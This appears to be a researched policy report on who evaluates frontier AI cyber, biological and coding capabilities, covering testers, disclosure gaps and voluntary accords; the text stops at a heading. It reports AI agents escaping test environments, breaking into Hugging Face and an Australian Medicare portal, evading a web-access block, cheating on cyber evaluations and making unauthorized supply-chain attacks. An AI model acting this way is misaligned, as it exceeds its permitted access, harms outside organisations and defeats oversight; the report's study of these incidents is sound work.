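# Independent evaluation of frontier AI cyber, biological and coding capabilities, and who should have a voice in it

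## What a capability evaluation is and who carries it out today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, known as developers or labs, test them for a few abilities that could do great harm: breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and doing the software work of building further AI. Governments have run their own tests since 2023, and nonprofit groups, security firms and academics also run tests. In Britain and the United States, this outside testing depends mostly on voluntary agreements with developers. People disagree about who should do the testing, judge the results and be told about them.

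### Capability, safeguards, tendencies and audits

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, distinguishes an evaluation, which is a single test, from an assessment, which adds expert analysis of what a set of results means for public safety. Most people use "evaluation" for both.

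Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can get out of a model. In a safeguard test, which is separate from a capability test, the tester plays an attacker and tries to get past them. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated method for doing this that worked against the best-defended systems. Capability tests are usually run with the safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests in which three OpenAI models were set to attack a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards off. AISI warned that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

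Capability evaluations differ from alignment or propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do when nobody is directing each step. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An equally skilled model that did this less often could get the same score on a capability test.

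Auditors examine the company that develops a model, using non-public information to check whether its claims about safety and security are true and whether its staff follow the procedures it has announced. A developer could pass with a very dangerous model if it had measured the danger honestly and guarded against it as promised.

### Why cyber, biology and coding

Developers worry about models' cyber abilities because they can multiply attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, in a later report on cyber risk, found two recurring concerns in its members' policies: that a model will let people with little training mount sophisticated attacks, and that a model will carry out a whole attack alone, around the clock and against many targets at once. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, as a warning threshold. But defenders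 need the same skill, because flaws have to be found before they can be fixed, so a high score is not by itself bad news.

In biology, the feared harm is rarer but possibly much larger. Making a weapon takes knowledge and practical skill, and a model acting as a patient expert tutor might supply some of what a novice lacks. Testers therefore care about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. The comparison should be with the tools people already have, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* compares against tools such as internet search. Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a task using a search engine, and 20 of another 50 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. Testers cannot responsibly set the real task, so they use harmless substitutes. AISI wants experts in the field to check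 that each substitute resembles the dangerous task closely enough to be informative.

Evaluators test coding because it contributes to other capabilities. Hacking consists largely of reading, writing and running code, and the two abilities have improved together. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which warned that a coming model might have reached the company's highest cyber threshold, reported gains in coding and cybersecurity in the same sentence. According to The Decoder, AISI also regards the hacking skill of recent models as a byproduct of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. AI research is also mostly software work, so a model that can do it could speed up the development of a stronger model and leave less time to test either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later release, lists "AI self-improvement"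 as a separate category alongside cybersecurity and biology. Coding is relevant to biology too. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information, which helps in judging whether restricting access to those tools is effective.

### One evaluation from start to finish

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a fairly good example of the usual sequence because both OpenAI and outsiders have described parts of it.

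An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm, how, and at which points a model's help would make the difference. The Frontier Model Forum suggests working from past disasters such as NotPetya, the malware that spread through companies worldwide in 2017. A developer uses its scenarios to set a threshold, the level of ability at which it has committed to act. A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold, called Critical, if it can, with tools, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Outsiders can contribute to scenarios, and governments have an advantage because the best information about real attackers is often secret. AISI built its recent simulated networks in consultation with Britain's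 National Cyber Security Centre.

Testers then have to turn the scenario into tasks. Question sets take the fewest resources. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions, which its makers keep private so that models cannot learn them in advance. For hacking, testers favour "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find something hidden in a target computer. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises; one of AISI's takes 32 steps to complete. The tests that take the most resources involve either experts who probe the model at length or novices who attempt a task with and without it, in what are called uplift studies. In 2024 AISI proposed moving to more intensive tests only when earlier results justified it. Automated tests would take a week or two including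 the write-up, and a worrying result would lead to manual work and finally to expert probing and uplift studies lasting several weeks.

Writing tasks is the easiest step for outsiders to take part in, because they can write a good task without seeing the model. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on Astra, used three collections of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one in which the model is given current, off-the-shelf software and hardware and a security objective, with no planted flaw to find.

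The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability through better prompts, software tools, extra training on similar tasks, the removal of safeguards and a larger computing budget. On the 32-step range, AISI found that models kept getting further as it raised their budgets towards 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). A tester who stopped at a tenth of that would have reported weaker models. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have lacked money, time or ingenuity. When a test misses an ability the model has, the result is called a false negative. AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker would.

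An outsider can do this step properly only if the developer grants the necessary access, such as a version of the model with the safeguards off and enough computing time. This access also carries risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

A captured flag or a multiple-choice answer can be scored automatically, but open answers need a grader. AISI uses a second language model with a marking scheme that experts wrote, and checks its marks against human ones. The same attempts can produce quite different headline figures. On one collection of 10 long attack scenarios, Irregular reports that Astra had an average success rate of 59% and succeeded at least once on 9 of them. The second figure is more relevant to anyone defending against an attacker who can try again.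 AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a careful tester reads what the model did as well as counting flags.

Deciding whether a score meets a threshold takes judgement, because the threshold is written in words. On 7 August, after a few days of internal results and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold. By the day of release, when it published its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet it. Irregular saw the model find and exploit serious flaws in a range of real systems, but did not see it succeed against "fully hardened" ones. Both accounts can be right, because nobody has settled how well defended a target must be to count as hardened. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is also no settled meaning for "best practice"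 security, or for the "significant" or "meaningful" uplift on which several thresholds depend. Outsiders can supply evidence and dispute the developer's interpretation, but the developer decides whether a model meets its own threshold.

The last step is the release decision. A developer can still release a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released Astra 27 days after the first warning. It had said that it would at first open the most advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers. No outside tester in the United States can veto a release. In 2024, AISI did not want its own tests to serve as a certificate of safety because it thought the science was not yet mature enough.

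### Who tests now

Developers' own teams have the earliest access and can test while a model is still in training. The Frontier Model Forum advises keeping the people who assess a model apart from the people who build it.

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By its own count, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. It tests models before and after release, examines their safeguards and tendencies as well as their capabilities, and publishes many of its findings.

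Its American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, known until autumn 2026 as CAISI and housed in the standards agency NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give it models for national security testing before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It also says the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

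Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence and cyber agency, decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered". Developers may then volunteer those models for government testing before release. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted access to "all the models", though Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he did not name any company that had provided an unreleased model.

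METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of the software and research tasks a model can finish on its own. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, designs tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. Apollo Research, in London, is best known for studying deception in models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists Apollo and AISI as outside testers of alignment.

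Commercial testers often work for both companies and governments. Irregular tests models with OpenAI and helped AISI build its advanced cyber tasks, as did Crystal Peak Security. Scale AI, which sells testing to businesses and governments, developed the 600 chemistry questions with CAISSI. Academics mostly contribute public tests, such as the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, which began at Princeton. They usually work on released models with the access any customer has.

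### What "independent" can mean

An evaluator can be independent in its funding, in how it was chosen, in its method and in its freedom to publish, but few are independent in all four ways.

An evaluator may depend on the developer for money or access. AISI, CAISI and the NSA are publicly funded, but a security firm may have the developer as a client, and a nonprofit that takes no fee may still need the developer to give it free use of the model. The developer's choice of testers can matter as much as funding. A developer can favour agreeable testers, or those whose methods suit its model, without anybody falsifying a result. Public funding does not fully remove an evaluator's dependence on developers, because AISI also needs their cooperation to get access to a model before release.

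Independence of method means that the tester decides which dangers to look for, which tasks to use and how long to test. AISI considers the choice of risks part of what makes outside testing legitimate. Overlap among testers somewhat weakens this kind of independence. Irregular helped write some of AISI's tasks, so if the two agree about a model's hacking ability, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between testers with no connection.

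A tester may have all of that and still be unable to share its findings. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), dated 26 June, addressed reports that CAISSI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News also reported the argument in favour of this arrangement, that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

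## Who knows what about a new model: developers, governments, companies and the public

Most of what anyone knows about a new model starts inside the company that trained it. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows things that the others need. Frontier model developers also lack some information that governments and the people who defend computer systems have.

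### What each party knows

A developer has several versions of a model. Anthropic, for example, keeps snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards, while its customers see only the finished product. A developer also has the complete logs of its tests and a record of how its own staff use the model, which can be more informative than the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for signs that it might damage the company's own systems before giving it to staff. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST. Anthropic also disclosed that late in its evaluations it had found oversights that might have led it to underestimate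 the model, which outsiders could not have known unless the company told them.

A company can hold a model's logs without having read them, so other people may learn what the model is doing before its developer does. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an OpenAI agent broke into the technology firm Hugging Face and kept going for days. OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

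Governments may have secret information about which foreign attackers are active and what they still find difficult, which helps in judging whether a new AI ability would change the threat. Governments also hold unpublished test results.

Companies that maintain or defend systems know how attacks and repairs go in practice. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, collects some of their experience. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The model was more useful to Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks because it could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which flaws to fix first. Repairs also vary in difficulty. In Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's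 response to Mythos* (2026), Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks explained that fixing the equipment on a cargo ship or a cell tower is harder than running a software update. A developer cannot learn from its own tests how long a water company would need to install a fix.

The public relies on press reports and whatever developers, governments and researchers choose to publish. Even officials sometimes depend on these sources. California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC) issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), three weeks after Anthropic announced the model, and misdated the announcement by a week.

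### What keeps the gap open

Some of the secrecy is commercial. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview because, it says, some passages would help people misuse the model and others are commercially sensitive. Readers can't judge those reasons without seeing the passages. Anthropic made the full text available to its technical staff and promised it to some outside reviewers, whom it said it would also ask whether the redactions were appropriate. METR saw withheld material when it reviewed a later Anthropic report.

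Publishing can also be dangerous. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the serious flaws the model had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so a full list would have shown attackers where to look. But without a list, outsiders could not check the claim that the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws, and Anthropic had not yet reported how many it had validated.

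The law discourages sharing too. In June testimony to a congressional subcommittee (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026), Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share with one another under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted companies to know when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. A company that reports an accident also risks having its report used as evidence against it.

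The level of hacking ability at which a model becomes "covered" under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and the US framework for testing such models is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what "covered" means.

Developers also choose which incidents to report. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. When a company reports only some incidents, readers cannot use those reports to estimate how often such incidents happen.

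Finally, developers can use a new model for weeks before they announce it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a government or bank that started preparing that day was six weeks behind the company.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to May 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February. In testing, the company found that the model could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release and planned to offer the model to a small number of partners for defensive work.

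According to NCT, a small news site, an accidental data leak revealed Anthropic's Mythos model to outsiders on 26 March, and three days later Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Anthropic has confirmed that it briefed the administration, as Cyber Daily reported in *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). The main uncertainty is how early it did so.

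On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and published a long safety document. It had already given the model to outside testers, including some in government. It now also gave access to more than 40 companies and organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for letting defenders repair their systems first. Within days, senior federal financial officials met the heads of major US banks to discuss the model, according to ARI's policy brief *After Mythos*.

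Access to the model varied widely across the US government. Axios' *Scoop* (21 April 2026) reported that the NSA was using it and that CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, was reportedly testing it. CISA, the federal agency that helps protect power plants and banks from hackers, had received a briefing but did not have the model, and the Treasury was still negotiating for access. A week earlier, Axios had reported that infrastructure security firms were also largely missing from the early rollout. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* noted that by the end of the month there were reports that a group of unauthorised users had gained access.

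Independent testing made Anthropic's general claim about Claude Mythos Preview more precise and gave readers a much clearer idea of the model's limits than the company's announcement alone. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed to complete a second range, which simulates an industrial site. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, because neither network had anyone defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

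Few readers could have known that those first results described a weaker model than the one already in use at more than 40 organisations. In mid-May AISI published a test of a newer version, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The press treated this as a new advance, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. But Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one that Glasswing partners had received on 7 April, so for about a month the best independent figures available to the public were for the weaker model.

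### The Medicare portal breach

In the Australian case, outsiders lacked information about an event. The dates are unusually clear because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and that there was no evidence the model had reached patient records or personal information.

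OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily inbox check and spent several days confirming that the flaw existed. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

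The delay therefore lasted about 92 days. OpenAI had the evidence in its logs for up to 54 days before finding it, then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australians. The government was responsible for the last nine days.

On 24 July, Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, drew attention to the Hugging Face break-in, another incident involving OpenAI's agents, in a notice for businesses and government bodies (ASD (2026)). OpenAI had not yet told the Australian government that one of its agents had entered an Australian government server five weeks earlier.

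Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response (ABC News, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). Albanese later called the breach's direct effects minor, but the same delay after a more harmful breach would have left officials unable to warn anyone or fix the flaw for almost three months.

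In November the government released the recommendations of an official review but withheld the full text, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The full text is now available from the prime minister's department as *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* and has a chapter on reporting obligations.

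### Were outsiders blindsided?

In early May the White House floated vetting frontier models before release, as regulators vet drugs, then backed away within 48 hours. In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey (2026) argued that the reversal mattered less than its cause, a jump in capability that had surprised the administration. He called this "fundamentally an information problem". He argued that the government has no reliable way to learn what frontier models can do as they emerge, so it will always be reacting, whichever kind of regulation it chooses. He wanted officials to have early, structured access to what developers see in their evaluations, classified where necessary. He also thought the government had caused part of the problem itself. In March the defence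 secretary had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which made it harder for Anthropic to keep the government informed.

Meserole in effect replied in testimony a month later, saying that the new models' abilities followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of that year scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. There were public signs in hacking too. An AI system found and patched a flaw in the database SQLite in 2024, a Berkeley team used ordinary commercial models to find 15 zero-days in the spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by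 that summer.

The software-repair figures are weak evidence for his claim. The test measures repair rather than attack, and scores are already so close to the maximum that large differences in failure rates look small. A model that scores 93% fails 7% of the tasks, about half as many as one that scores 87%. The record of zero-days is better evidence, because it shows that models had been finding real flaws for nearly two years.

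An attack requires both finding a flaw and developing a working exploit for it, and Epoch AI's analysis suggests that the surprise was in exploit development. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure that skill, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance in finding flaws was. Recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget.

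Experts measuring the trend also had trouble keeping up with it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" the faster rate, The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

Meserole is right about the direction of the trend but too confident about the timing. On Epoch AI's central estimate, extending the trend would have put exploit development at this level around November 2026, but it came in April. Seven months is a long time for an organisation that is replacing old equipment or hiring security staff. The large developers fund Meserole's employer and have an interest in the view that nothing unexpected happened, but his evidence is public and anyone can check it. He also conceded that policymakers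 knew little about the trend, and he wanted stronger channels for telling them, which is close to what Bailey proposed.

"Blindsided" is also too strong for much of the federal government. If the March reports are accurate, senior officials had at least a week's warning, and the NSA was using the model within two weeks of the announcement. CISA was briefed, but it had lost more than a third of its workforce, and more information would have helped only if it had the people to act on it. "Blindsided" better describes infrastructure operators and their security firms, most of which had neither a briefing nor access to the model.

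### What testing could reveal and what developers would have to disclose

Testing lets outsiders learn what a model can do without seeing how the developer trained it or trusting the developer's account. More and earlier testing would have closed much of the knowledge gap over Mythos Preview, provided that testers had the same version as the partners.

Only the developer has records of its unannounced models, what agents have been doing in its training runs, how staff are using a model, and what mistakes it made in evaluating one. Outsiders cannot learn these things from capability tests, which would not have revealed the Medicare breach either, so they depend on the developer's goodwill unless the law requires disclosure. In April 2026 Just Security counted two US states with enforceable duties on frontier developers: California, whose law took effect in January, and New York, whose law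 takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose what their models can do, but neither lets a regulator halt a release. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document capabilities and reduce serious risks, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026, but does not specify how much reduction is enough.

Australia has proposed a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly. But the country's AI review recommendations only ask officials to consider deadlines for reporting and do not create a duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Services Australia already knew of a similar gap. It acknowledged in its data breach plans that it could not compel outside organisations to share information when a breach affected credentials it had issued,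 according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

A duty to report covers only what the developer has noticed. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach on the day it documented it, the Australians would have heard at least 29 days sooner, but the evidence would still have sat unread for weeks before that. Shortening those weeks would take a separate duty to monitor agents while they run, and shortening the nine-day delay in Canberra would take more staff to handle the inbox. Someone would also have to ask defenders what they know about attacks and repairs, because developers do not have that information and neither testing nor disclosure by developers would supply it.

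## The view that developers should lead and choose their outside testers

Some people think the developer should run the main tests, decide when outsiders would help, and choose those outsiders. Testing in the United States already works largely this way. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a document that does not change that.

### The case for developer-led testing

A developer can test a model during training and act on the results. If an early version is too helpful with dangerous virology, the developer can change the training data, train the model to refuse, or delay the release. An outside tester who found the same problem could only report it. OpenAI strengthened its protections for GPT-6 Astra before release in response to its own test results.

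Developers also have the computing power and staff for testing. The people who trained a model are better placed to draw out its full ability, while a less experienced tester may miss a capability and give false reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) adds that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. After the signing, Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them.

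The last argument is that each outside organisation holding dangerous test material is another place someone could steal it from. Such material includes lists of unpatched software flaws and transcripts in which a model gives good advice about a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people get around them, and that some tests depend on trade secrets or on systems that a company cannot share securely.

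The argument about timing and repair is hard to answer, because nobody else can retrain the model. The argument about skill is weaker, since a developer can give outsiders computing time and advice. The argument about containment is the weakest of the three, given recent incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident, so developers have not been uniquely careless, but they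 can't claim that they run dangerous tests safely.

### What the Frontier Model Forum wants outsiders to do

The large developers' association thinks that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it. Its report describes three functions.

In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own assessment. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of the threshold for doing AI research on its own, an outsider could rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum says that reruns often reveal mistakes in the original testing or show that a small change in a prompt alters the result. When a result is this close to a threshold, either finding could reverse the conclusion. Confirmation can also mean reviewing the design of a test. A biologist might ask whether a set of questions about laboratory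 protocols covers the step that holds back a would-be weapon maker, or only measures general knowledge of microbiology. Finally, a reviewer can examine the reasoning from the results to a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".

Robustness means testing the same safety claim with a different method chosen by the outsider. The outsider might write new hacking tasks or attack the safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its automated method. This can expose a danger that the developer's tests were not designed to find.

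Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A company with no specialist in a certain class of pathogens might hire one to design a test, and a company short of staff might bring in extra testers in the weeks before a release. These outsiders work more like contractors than judges, because their main job is to help the developer do its own assessment.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessment is especially valuable when a model is near or past a danger threshold, when the developer relies on a new kind of safeguard, and when the subject is so specialised or secret that the company lacks the necessary data. For a model far from any threshold, a targeted confirmation may be enough. The developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look.

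This rule is circular because a developer learns how close its model is to a threshold from its own tests. If those tests miss an ability, the developer will believe the model is far from the threshold and ask for the lightest outside check, which is the least likely to correct the mistake. Requiring outsiders to test every new frontier model with their own methods would avoid this, but it would cost more and take up the time of the few capable testers on models that probably don't need outside testing.

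The association acknowledges that confirmation has limits. Someone who reviews only the design of a test will not notice that a developer ran it badly. Documents show a reviewer how the company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work under attack.

### Earlier pledges on outside access

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven US companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that they agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, in areas including biology and cybersecurity. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering similar issues came into force. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

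The idea returned in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Elon Musk wanted rivals, including three or four leading Chinese companies, to test one another's models before release. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process.

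Musk's proposal is an unusual form of industry control. Rival developers have skill and computing power that most outsiders lack. They have a reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate what they find. Few companies would want a competitor to study an unreleased model.

On 24 September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) referred to key companies "having committed to giving outside evaluators access to operations". It probably meant these mid-September statements, since the White House document came five days later. "Committed" overstates them, because they were mostly public appeals, and OpenAI's support for a bill would bind it only if Congress passed the bill. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, treated the statements as calls for embedded evaluation and listed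 what would make it credible. Its conditions included that evaluators have full editorial control over what they write, and that developers not own them, govern them or tie their pay to their findings. It also said each company should take in several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree.

A developer that chooses its own testers also needs testers whom others will believe. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

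### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, Trump released the signed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" under the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although the AI Evaluator Forum's letter had named its chief executive among those calling for embedded evaluators.

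The text is short, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its substance. It sets out four layers of control for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
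2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from everyone involved and sees that problems get fixed.

The promised board oversight would therefore come from a committee of each company's own directors. The accord does not create a joint board that could compare the companies or overrule one of them.

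The Frontier Model Forum describes the third layer as confirmation. An auditor could provide this by checking that a company's monitoring works as designed, without running any new tests of whether the model can break into a network. The word "evaluator" allows for more than this, but the company decides whether to go further. The phrase "as intended" also refers to the company's own intentions, so a company that set modest controls and ran them properly could get a clean report.

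The accord names no auditors and has no legal force (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord also asks for less than Amodei and OpenAI had called for two weeks earlier. According to Deutscher, the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, so the accord may not change much about how they work.

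The signatories and the government disagreed about how much the signatories had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also described it as a start. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

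The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By 4 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had made another voluntary pledge, this time in Britain. They signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The public cannot learn from either step whether a company has appointed the auditor or board committee it promised in September.

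### Should companies mark their own work?

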